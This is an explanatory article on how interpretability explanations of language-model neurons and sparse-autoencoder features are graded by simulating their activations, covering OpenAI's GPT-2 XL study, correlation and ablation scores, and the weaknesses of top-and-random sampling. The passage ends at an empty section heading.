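# Scoring interpretability explanations by how well they predict unit activations

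## What it means to grade an explanation by prediction

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that takes in text split into tokens (words and pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. For each token, the network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what these numbers do, so nobody can look up what any of them means. Interpretability research tries to find out. One common method is to pick one of these numbers, collect the texts on which it is high, and write a short description such as "mentions of years".

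Language models now write hundreds of thousands of such descriptions, too many for people to check by eye, and a description can sound right but be wrong. The usual remedy is to grade descriptions by prediction. A second model reads the description and some text, guesses the unit's activation at each token, and is scored on how well its guesses match the actual activations.

### Units, activations and explanations

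The simplest thing to describe is a neuron, which is one position in one layer of the network. Its activation is the number it outputs at a token, and the neuron "fires" when that number is above zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broader word "unit" for any part of a network that turns an input into one number, including neurons and weighted combinations of neurons.

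Single neurons are hard to describe because most of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the imaginary example of a unit that fires on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. The standard account is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

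A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the numbers in one layer of the model, and it works in two steps:

f_i(x) = ReLU(W(φ(x) − b_d) + b_e)_i

φ̂(x) = b_d + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

φ(x) is the layer's list of numbers at token x. The encoder, with weights W and offsets b_d and b_e, turns that list into a much longer list of feature activations f_i(x). ReLU sets every negative result to zero. The decoder rebuilds the original list by multiplying each active feature's fixed direction d_i by its activation and adding up the results. Training pushes the rebuilt list φ̂(x) towards the original while keeping most features at zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses autoencoders with up to 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time.

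Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, but this isn't guaranteed. Across hundreds of autoencoders, Zhang and Wang found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. Features are still better candidates than neurons for a one-line description, and each is a unit in the sense above, with an activation at every token.

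An explanation is a short text about what a unit responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues define its goal as a human-readable approximation of the function that maps the input to the unit's activation. A good explanation lets a reader tell which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. This suggests testing an explanation by having a reader use it to predict activations.

### From people predicting models to models predicting units

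The idea, called simulatability, is older than its use on neurons. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines it strictly as a person's ability to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Deep networks fail this test, and Lipton pointed out that linear models with enough inputs and rule lists that are too long also fail it.

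Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed experiments that test explanations without requiring people to follow the model's arithmetic. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and must work out what change to the input would produce a different one. An explanation is good if someone who has it can predict what the model will do.

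People who can predict a model's output do not always make good use of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Everyone got the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. People who saw a transparent model with two inputs were better at guessing what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

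Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a stricter design. They had 32 undergraduates predict a model's outputs, study explanations of other examples, and then predict the same outputs again, so that any gain could be credited to the explanations. The researchers balanced the test items between the model's right and wrong answers, because participants could otherwise do well by simply solving the task. Only one of ten combinations of explanation method and data type gave a clear gain. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, raised participants' accuracy on tables of personal data by 11 points from a baseline of about 71%.

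The participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones helped. This is perhaps the best argument for prediction tests, because it means an explanation's appeal to readers is poor evidence that it helps.

Such studies are slow and expensive, which made replacing the human participant attractive. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a language model as the simulator, which makes the predictions. It subtracted the accuracy the simulator reached with the input alone, and it treated explanations that gave away the answer as a separate group. To check the substitute, three of the researchers made the predictions themselves on 600 items. Their item-by-item scores agreed only loosely with the model's, with a rank correlation of 0.29. Humans were also better at predicting human answers, and models at predicting model answers,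 so the two are not interchangeable as simulators.

The use of language models as simulators spread anyway. *ConSim* (2025) relies on one, while *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) still tests with both people and models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that such simulators can make predictions without using the explanation at all.

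In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had a language model predict the activations of single neurons. In the older experiments, the simulator predicted the model's output, so a successful simulator had shown some grasp of the model's behaviour. An activation is an internal number, and predicting it well reveals something about behaviour only if that number affects the output.

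### Correlation, precision and recall

The usual grade is the simulation score, the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses it, prompting the simulator for numbers from 0 to 10 and correlating them with the true activations.

In an invented six-token fragment, a unit fires on years, but the explainer, the model that writes the explanation, describes it a little too broadly as "dates". The simulator then predicts a strong activation on "June" as well as on the year. The table also shows what the simulator might predict from two other explanations.

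| | Either | in | 1999 | or | June | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "dates" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted from "years" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "the year 1999" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a for the true activations, s for the predicted ones, and a bar for an average, the correlation is

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √( Σ(a_i − ā)² × Σ(s_i − s̄)² )

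The numerator grows when both lists are above or below their averages at the same tokens. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. For "dates", the true activations average 2.33 and the predictions average 5. The products in the numerator add up to 70, and the two sums of squares are 67.33 and 150. So r = 70 / √(67.33 × 150), or about 0.70.

The same calculation gives 0.985 for "years". The score is below 1 only because the simulator predicted 10 for both years, while the unit's actual activations were 8 and 6. The single false alarm on "June" therefore lowers the score by about 0.29, nearly all of the gap between 0.70 and a perfect score.

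Dividing every prediction for "dates" by ten gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The numerator shrinks to 7 and the second sum of squares to 1.5, so the score is 7 / √(67.33 × 1.5), which is again 0.70. Adding a constant to every prediction also leaves the score unchanged, since the formula subtracts the average. The score therefore depends on the pattern of highs and lows, not on their absolute size. This is useful because a simulator cannot infer from the word "years" whether the unit peaks at 8 or at 0.8.

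The correlation is undefined if the unit stays at zero throughout the sample, because the denominator is then zero. This happens easily with autoencoder features, because Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate a given feature below 0.01%.

A correlation also combines two kinds of error that are often worth separating. The explanation "the year 1999" is too narrow and misses the firing on "2003", but its score of 0.76 is close to the 0.70 for the explanation that is too broad. Precision and recall separate these errors. Precision is the share of predicted firings that occur, and recall is the share of actual firings that the explanation predicts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applies both measures to explanations, counting only whether the unit fires and not how strongly.

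The explanation "dates" predicts that the unit fires on three of the six tokens. The unit fires on two of those three and on no others, so the explanation's precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1. The explanation "the year 1999" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2.

An explanation can easily score well on recall or precision alone. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall, "dog" has perfect precision, and only "pet" has both. A test that uses only inputs on which the unit fires can measure only recall, so it cannot detect that an explanation is too broad.

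### Three claims behind one score

Suppose an explanation scores 0.9. Saying that researchers now know what the unit does can mean at least three things, and the score is direct evidence for only one of them.

**The explanation predicts when the unit fires.** Correlation, precision and recall measure this, but the result holds only for texts like those in the test. When OpenAI announced the work on neurons, it warned that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism that produces the activation.

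**The predicted activations could replace the real ones without changing the model's output.** Bills and colleagues at OpenAI also tested for this, using a method they called ablation scoring. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the method in *Automated Interpretability*. The experimenter runs the model with the simulator's predictions in place of the neuron's real activations, and measures how far the output probabilities move. The experimenter then does the same with the neuron held at its average value. The score is 1 minus the first shift divided by the second. A score of 1 means that the output did not move, and 0 means that the predictions did no better than the average. Because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

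Correlation is an imperfect proxy for how well predicted activations can replace the real ones. Predictions at a tenth of the true strength keep their correlation but may ruin the model's output if they are put back into the model without rescaling. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, swapped one block of a language model for a wider, sparser imitation, had a language model write explanations of its neurons, and replaced the neurons' activations with ones predicted from those explanations. The model's prediction error rose about as much as if they had replaced the block's whole output with zeros. This shows that a set of plausible explanations can be far from a working substitute. It does not show that correlation is a bad proxy for a single unit, because replacing many units at once combines their errors and is a much harsher test than replacing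 one.

An explanation can predict a unit's activations perfectly without saying what the unit does to the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "full stops" is true in both cases, and a simulator given it could reach a correlation of 1. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones would not distinguish the two cases either, because if the predictions are exact, the output stays the same whichever function the neuron has.

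The neuron might also have no effect on the model's output, if later layers don't use its activations. Huang and colleagues distinguish between a concept that a unit encodes and a concept that the model uses. To test whether the model uses a concept, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by forcing the neuron on where there is no full stop and checking whether a capital letter becomes more likely.

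An explanation can also describe a feature's effect well but be hard to use for predicting its activations. In a 2024 post, EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open tools for this work, described a feature in the language model Pythia that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks. No pattern in those tokens explains why it fires, but it clearly makes words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. "Promotes female pronouns" is a good account of that feature, but a simulator could use it to predict activations only by working out, from the preceding text, where Pythia was about to give such a word a higher probability.

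## OpenAI's simulation score for GPT-2 neurons

Bills and colleagues introduced the simulation score in May 2023 in a study of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had released in 2019. They generated and scored an explanation for each of the model's 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400). GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was both the explainer and the simulator.

### From excerpts to an explanation

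OpenAI first ran GPT-2 XL on a large sample of its training text and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) put the sample at 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. For each neuron, GPT-4 then saw the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. Zhang and Wang also give five, but Atkinson and Feucht give the top 20 from a sample of 50,000 excerpts.

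GPT-4 received each excerpt as a list, with one token per line and the neuron's activation beside it, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. If a neuron peaks at 8, an activation of 8 becomes 10 and an activation of 4 becomes 5. The prompt began with a few worked examples from other neurons, each with its explanation, and GPT-4 then wrote the explanation for the new neuron.

The team chose excerpts with strong peaks because those worked best. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), adding text with weaker activations lowered the scores, and adding more text barely raised them. The excerpts given to GPT-4 therefore included weaker activations only alongside a strong one.

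The list format is hard to read and takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone. Lee and colleagues tried simpler prompts, such as the plain excerpt followed by the tokens on which the neuron fired most strongly. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, this raised the average simulation score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 the average went from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the noise, so the awkward prompt was evidently not what limited GPT-4's score.

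### Reading a prediction off the simulator

The simulator gets the explanation and some new excerpts without their activations. Its prompt states that activations run from 0 to 10 and that most will be 0.

Bills and colleagues took the predictions directly from the simulator's probabilities for the next token. In the token-by-token method, the prompt contains the explanation and the text up to one token, and asks for the activation at that token. The experimenter takes the probabilities of the answers "0" to "10", rescales them to add up to 1, and uses them to compute an average. If the simulator puts 60% on 0, 10% on 5 and 30% on 10, the predicted activation is

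0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.5

When the simulator is uncertain, the average gives an intermediate prediction, which helps its correlation. If the neuron is inactive, a prediction of 3.5 lowers the correlation less than a prediction of 10.

This method needs a separate prompt for every token. Grading one neuron on ten excerpts of 64 tokens takes 640 prompts, and grading every neuron in GPT-2 XL would take almost 200 million.

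The all-at-once method needs one prompt per excerpt. The prompt lists every token in the excerpt, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. The experimenter looks up the probabilities the simulator gave to the numbers 0 to 10 at each "unknown", without having it generate any text, and averages the numbers weighted by those probabilities, as before. This works because the activations in the worked examples are also "unknown" at first and then switch to real numbers partway through, so a number is always a plausible continuation. The method loses a little information because the experimenter sees only the 15 most probable tokens at each position and has to ignore any number outside them.

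With either method, the simulator can use only a token and the text before it to predict the neuron's activation on that token. This suits GPT-2 XL, whose neuron activations also depend only on the current and earlier tokens.

Both methods also require access to the simulator's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as their simulator for this reason, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Other versions of the test, including the one in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, have the simulator write its predictions as text. This removes the averaging over possible answers and allows formatting mistakes to affect the score. In one implementation, the simulator must copy each token and write a number beside it. If it miscopies the text, the program records a zero for every token in the excerpt, just as it would if the simulator had predicted that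 the neuron never fires.

### Calibration and the scoring set

The predictions run from 0 to 10, but each neuron has its own scale. Calibration converts a prediction s into the neuron's units with a straight line, c·s + d. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that Bills and colleagues derived c and d from the correlation between predicted and true activations. The usual line of this kind is the least-squares fit:

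c = r × (σ_a / σ_s)

d = ā − c × s̄

Here r is the correlation between the true and predicted activations, σ_a and σ_s are their standard deviations, and ā and s̄ are their averages. In the earlier six-token example, the simulator used the explanation "dates" to predict 10 at three tokens where the true activations were 8, 0 and 6. The fit gives c = 0.47 and d = 0, so each 10 becomes 4.7, the average of those three activations. A worse explanation has a lower r, which makes the fitted line flatter. If r is zero, c is zero and every calibrated prediction equals the neuron's average activation.

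Calibration does not change the simulation score as long as the slope is positive. It matters only when an experimenter puts the predictions back into the model.

The standard scoring set is a top-and-random sample of ten excerpts: five that contain some of the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random from the training text. The score is a single correlation over all 640 tokens, not an average of one correlation per excerpt. A simulator therefore scores higher if it correctly predicts which excerpts the neuron fires in, as well as which tokens it fires on within them.

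Bills and colleagues also computed scores on random excerpts alone, but these scores are unreliable for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in a thousand, independently of the tokens around it. Five random excerpts contain 320 tokens, and the chance that the neuron fires on none of them, which leaves the correlation undefined, is 0.999³²⁰, or about 73%. Adding top excerpts fixes this but biases the score towards strong activations.

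Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for using the mixed sample. A polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that covers everything it responds to, so a low score on random text could result from the neuron's polysemanticity rather than a flaw in the method. Scoring on the mixed sample tested the method as if someone had already solved polysemanticity.

### The ablation score

Bills and colleagues regarded the ablation score, which puts the simulated activations back into the model, as the better test of an explanation. Its full formula is

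ablation score = 1 − E_x[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E_x[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's normal output on text x, a probability distribution over possible next tokens at every position. In the numerator, the experimenter sets neuron n to its simulated activations s(x), after calibration. In the denominator, the neuron stays at its average activation μ. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the changed and normal outputs, averaged over positions, and E_x is an average over texts.

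The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. To compare P and Q, one first computes their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2, and then

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

with each sum running over all possible next tokens. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2 if they have no token in common.

Suppose that replacing a neuron's activations with their average changes the output by 0.010, and replacing them with the simulated activations changes it by only 0.002. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.002/0.010, or 0.8. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and negative if they change it more than the average does.

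Calibration is essential here because the predictions have to be on the neuron's scale. It also gives useless explanations a score of 0. If the predictions have zero correlation with the neuron's activations, the calibrated predictions all equal the average activation, so the numerator and denominator are equal.

An ablation score measures an explanation and its calibration together, so it depends on how the experimenter chooses c and d. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* applied a version of the test to image classifiers and chose c and d to make the ablation score as high as possible. The scores were noticeably higher than with the correlation-based values, but the calculation took more computing.

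The ablation score's main advantage is that it weights errors by their effect on the model's output. A wrong prediction doesn't lower the score at a token where the neuron has no influence on the output, whereas correlation counts errors of the same size equally everywhere. The team relied on correlation because the ablation score takes much more computation. A single run of GPT-2 XL over a text gives the true activations of all 307,200 neurons, which are all that correlation requires. The ablation score requires two more runs over every text for each neuron.

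The ablation score doesn't measure how much a neuron matters, because the formula divides by the neuron's own effect. If holding one neuron at its average changes the output by 0.1 and doing the same to another changes it by 0.0001, both can score 1. The weaker neuron's score is a ratio of two tiny numbers, so noise can easily distort it. The score also doesn't show which words became more or less likely.

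### How well GPT-4's explanations scored

Most of the explanations scored poorly. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that GPT-4's simulations for 400 neurons from OpenAI's released data had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations on the mixed sample. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that the predictions account for after a least-squares calibration, so an explanation with this score accounts for less than 3% of the variation, compared with 64% for one that scores 0.8.

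OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues, who later audited a sample of these neurons, put the number at about 1,700. Both figures are less than 1% of the model's neurons. OpenAI described most of these high-scoring neurons as not very interesting, and said that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting neurons.

Scores also fell with depth. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers. The high-scoring neurons may therefore be mainly ones that respond to particular words, whose activations are easy to describe and predict.

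Bills and colleagues used a token-lookup table as a baseline. For each token, the table predicts the neuron's average activation on that token regardless of context, so "bank" gets the same value in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. In a second version, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the highest entries in the table instead of from the excerpts. If the table predicts a neuron well, a list of words is enough to explain it. Neurons that the table predicts badly are better candidates for subtler explanations. Dan Mossing, one of the team, used the comparison to find some of these, including neurons that respond to similes.

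A low score can have several causes. Contractors wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so the explainer was one cause. The simulator also fell short of human performance, and some neurons may have no short explanation. To study the explainer separately, the team created "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with known explanations. If the explainer gets a puzzle wrong, the error can't be due to the simulator or to a neuron that has no short explanation. Lee and colleagues counted 19 puzzles.

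Scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own explanation and then revised the explanation based on the neuron's actual responses to them. Scores were also higher when more capable models wrote the explanations, and when the team trained the models being explained with different activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its activation.

Neurons chosen for their high scores tend to score lower when graded again. Lee and colleagues chose neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, had GPT-4 explain them again with OpenAI's original prompt, and got an average score of 0.23. Their weaker simulator probably explains some of the drop. Selection probably explains some too, because a score from ten excerpts depends partly on chance, and the cut-off lets in neurons whose first scores were high by chance.

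### Do people prefer the explanations that score well?

GPT-4 both writes the explanations and predicts activations from them, so a phrase in an explanation could lead it to the right predictions through associations that no human reader shares. The explanation would then score well without helping people understand the neuron. As a check, Bills and colleagues asked people to judge explanations and found that they preferred those with higher scores.

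Lee and colleagues found much the same with their own prompts. Five of the researchers rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced each one, giving 240 evaluations per explainer. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the prompt with the highest simulation scores also got the highest average rating, 4.31, and the prompt with the lowest scores got the lowest, 3.49. When GPT-4 wrote them, the prompts did not differ clearly on either measure.

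But raters gave GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt an average of 4.37 out of 5, even though such explanations had a simulation score of only 0.23 on the same kind of neurons. The raters had looked at each neuron's activations on OpenAI's website and thought the explanations fitted them well. Human preference is decent evidence against a private code but weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. Hase and Bansal had already found that people's ratings of explanations do not predict which ones help them.

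### Fitting directions to the score

If neurons are polysemantic, some other unit in the same layer might be easier to explain. Bills and colleagues looked for such units among directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's neurons. If h(x) is the list of a layer's activations at token x and v is a list of weights, one for each neuron, then the direction's activation is

u(x) = v · h(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + …

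A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The search starts from a direction with random weights and alternates between two steps. First, GPT-4 explains the current direction and predicts its activations, as it would for a neuron. Then the experimenter keeps those predictions fixed and adjusts the weights to raise the correlation between the predictions and the direction's real activations. With the predictions fixed, the correlation is a smooth function of the weights, so calculus gives the best adjustment.

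Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions found this way in layer 10 had an average score of 0.718 on the mixed sample. The layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The average direction scored higher than about 98.5% of the neurons the team had explained.

Neurons may have been the wrong units to explain. GPT-4 could write explanations that scored 0.7 when it had a suitable unit to describe, so a poor explainer or simulator can't explain all of the low scores for neurons. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders in the hope of finding directions that are easier to describe than neurons.

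For neurons, a high score had to come from the explanation fitting the neuron, because GPT-2's training had fixed every neuron before GPT-4 explained it. In the search, however, the unit also changes to fit the explanation. The second step is in effect a linear regression of the simulator's predictions on the layer's activations. With 6,400 weights and only 640 tokens in a scoring set, this regression could match almost any list of predictions perfectly, so the score is meaningful only on text that wasn't used in the fit.

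A high score on new text would show that the layer contains enough information to reproduce the simulator's predictions, but GPT-2 may not use that information in that form. For example, an early layer still carries a lot of information about which word it is processing, so a direction for the word "the" could score very well even if nothing later in the model depends on it. The search also favours directions that GPT-4 can describe easily, which may not be the ones that matter most in GPT-2's computation.

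The search can even favor directions that match the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the explanation is "years", and the simulator wrongly predicts activations on four-digit prices as well. Changing the weights so that the direction also fires on those prices would raise the score but make "years" a less accurate description.

Optimising the explanation instead of the unit carries a milder version of the same risk. If a researcher generates twenty explanations of a neuron and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be partly due to luck on those ten excerpts, and perhaps partly due to quirks of the simulator. Scoring the chosen explanation on fresh excerpts removes the luck but not the effect of the quirks. Checking for that requires a different kind of test, such as the ablation score or human predictions. Sparse autoencoders are not usually trained on explanation scores, so a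 high score for one of their features is more independent evidence than the 0.718 for fitted directions.

### The limits that OpenAI stated

Besides warning about unfamiliar text and effects on the output, OpenAI pointed out that a short explanation may not suit many neurons. Some fire on "five or six different things with no discernible pattern", as Zhang and Wang quote in their summary of the work. Others might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A one-line description of such a neuron deserves a low score, but a longer description might score higher.

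The method also treats each neuron separately. OpenAI wanted to eventually explain whole circuits, in which many neurons work together with attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. Describing every neuron separately would not explain how they combine to produce a complex behaviour.

Cost was another limit, since every neuron needs its own explanation and simulations from a large model. OpenAI argued that the approach would improve along with AI, because better models would write better explanations. Its own experiments only partly support this. According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores rose slowly with the size of the explainer model but fell steeply with the size of the model being explained. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. The trend is least favourable for OpenAI's largest models, which are the ones it eventually wanted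 to check for problems such as dishonesty.

The team also noticed that the explanations tended to be too broad. The simulation score is poor at detecting this because five random excerpts seldom include the texts that would expose it.

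## Top-activating texts against random texts

Random texts would be the fairest test of an explanation, because they show how a unit behaves on the text a model normally processes. But many units rarely fire on them. If a unit fires on 1 text in 10,000, it would take about 250,000 random texts to find 25 on which it fires, and the simulator would have to run on all of them.

In a small random sample the unit may never fire, which leaves the correlation undefined and can make simpler measures misleading. Zhang and Wang show this with their imaginary unit for Socrates and Los Angeles, which fires on about 0.01% of tokens. If no test text mentions either, the explanation "Socrates" gets perfect accuracy by predicting zero every time, as does any other explanation whose subject is missing from the sample. Conversely, if a unit fires almost everywhere, the sample contains no text on which it is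 inactive, so false alarms cannot occur.

Half of a top-and-random sample consists of texts that are extremely rare in normal use. The resulting score is stable but doesn't reflect how well the explanation predicts activations on normal text.

### A unit for "stop" after "don't"

EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't". An explainer that sees "stop" marked in every example could easily describe the feature as "the word stop", which is too broad.

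Suppose that "stop" appears in 1 text out of 1,000 and the unit fires in 1 out of 10,000. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the unit is either on or off and that the simulator applies the explanation without mistakes. The explanation then has a recall of 1, because it predicts every firing, but a precision of only 0.1, because nine out of ten predicted firings are false alarms.

When predictions and activations are all on or off and recall is 1, the correlation simplifies to

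r = √(precision × specificity)

Specificity is the share of inactive texts that the explanation correctly predicts to be inactive. Here it is 0.9991, because only 9 texts in 10,000 are false alarms. Over a large random sample, the score is therefore √(0.1 × 0.9991), or about 0.32. For a rare unit, specificity is so close to 1 that the score is roughly the square root of precision.

Now suppose the experimenter uses the 25 texts with the strongest activations and 25 random ones. The top texts all contain "don't stop", so the explanation gets them right. It can fail only if one of the random texts contains "stop" without "don't" before it. The chance of that is

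1 − 0.9991²⁵ ≈ 2.2%

In the other 98% of tests, the predictions match the activations on all 50 texts and the score is 1. One false alarm alongside 25 correct predictions only lowers the score to 0.96. The correct explanation, "stop after don't", also scores 1, so the test almost never shows which explanation is better.

Adding random texts helps only slowly. The experimenter would need about 3,300 of them for a 95% chance of finding a false alarm. Those texts would produce about three false alarms, compared with 25 correct predictions from the top texts, so the score would still be about 0.94.

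The version that Bills and colleagues used is slightly better at catching overly broad explanations, because it grades every token. A top excerpt contains 63 tokens besides the one with the strongest activation, and an explanation that covers common words, such as "verbs", would wrongly predict activation on some of them. Grading every token still misses explanations that are too broad in a rarer way. For example, a second "stop" without "don't" is unlikely to appear in the same excerpt.

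EleutherAI described random counterexamples as a weak signal for precision and warned that the problem gets worse as features become sparser and more specific. It credited this warning to Gao and colleagues, who had studied large sparse autoencoders at OpenAI. According to Zhang and Wang, Gao and colleagues used a similar example, a feature for "don't stop" or "can't stop", and measured precision and recall separately to avoid the problem.

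### Damaging a correct explanation on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues developed two general tests of scoring methods based on this concern. They start with a list that marks each text or image 1 if the explanation applies to it and 0 if it does not.

The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. If the original list describes the unit well, a sound scoring method should give both damaged lists a lower score. The researchers rescaled every score to between 0 and 1 and counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001. A method passed if the scores of over 90% of units fell by this much in every version of the tests.

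The study tested 18 scoring methods, including those from 19 earlier studies, on units from eight image and language settings. The top-and-random version used 25 inputs drawn from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 drawn from the whole dataset. The table shows the share of real units for which each damaged list scored lower.

| Scoring method | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
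|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |

Correlation passes both tests with uniform sampling but fails with top-and-random sampling, mainly because it often doesn't detect extra labels. This makes it more like recall, which can't detect them at all. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found high error rates even among OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations.

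Besides correlation, only four methods passed: cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but becomes almost useless for choosing explanations if the experimenter adds 1 to every activation, a change that doesn't affect correlation.

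When an explanation is too broad, the explainer is more likely to have written "animal" for a dog unit than to have added a random set of pictures. The researchers therefore repeated the extra-labels test on an image classifier's output units, replacing each correct class with the next broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Correlation over the full dataset fell for 99.6% of these units. With top-and-random sampling it fell for only 70.1%, compared with 47.5% when the extra labels were random. The increase is probably due to size, since a broader category can cover far more than twice as many pictures and so cause more false alarms.

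A second experiment was closer to how researchers use these scores. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose function they already knew, such as the output unit for a particular class, and paired each one with the correct explanation and many wrong ones. They measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. The result is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect pair, and about 0 for random guessing. Correlation got 0.877 with uniform sampling and 0.661 with top-and-random sampling. Recall alone got 0.672, so in this experiment the random half of the sample added nothing to what the top half could show. A rank correlation with top-and-random sampling, which two Anthropic studies had used to grade autoencoder features, got 0.342.

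These gaps partly reflect the size of the samples. The top-and-random scores came from 50 inputs, while the ordinary correlation used the whole dataset. A uniform sample of 50 would have done badly too, because for most rare units it would have contained no activations. The experiment shows that top-and-random sampling is a poor substitute for a full evaluation, but it does not show that an experimenter who can test only 50 texts should draw them uniformly. The researchers also caution that units with known functions, many of them in a model's last layer, may differ from the hidden units that most explanations describe.

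### Why rare units cause most of the failures

Oikarinen and colleagues investigated the problem by simulating ideal units, which fire exactly when their concept is present, and varying how often they fire. Doubling the number of positive labels lowers precision to 0.5. For a rare unit, this lowers the full correlation from 1 to about √0.5, or 0.71, however rare the unit is.

With top-and-random sampling, the score falls only if at least one of the 25 random inputs has an extra label. If the unit fires on a share γ of inputs, the extra labels also cover a share γ, and the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − γ)²⁵. This formula closely matches the simulation results.

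| How often the unit fires | Chance of drawing an extra label | Simulated tests in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.1% |

The score fails for units that rarely fire because the random half is too small to contain the texts where an overly broad explanation would be wrong. This especially affects sparse autoencoders, whose training pushes features to fire rarely. If a feature fires in 1 text out of 10,000, an explanation twice as broad as it should be would score lower in about one test out of 400. Scores are also not comparable between units with different firing rates, because the test is less likely to detect an overly broad explanation of the rarer unit.

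Plain accuracy, the share of texts for which the prediction is right, fails for a related reason. The explanation "the word stop" has an accuracy of 99.91%, almost all of it from texts that don't contain the word. When a unit is rarely active, nearly every explanation is right on most texts because it predicts no activation for them. These easy cases add very little to correlation over a full sample, so correlation still penalises false alarms when a unit is rare.

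### Explanations that cover one meaning out of several

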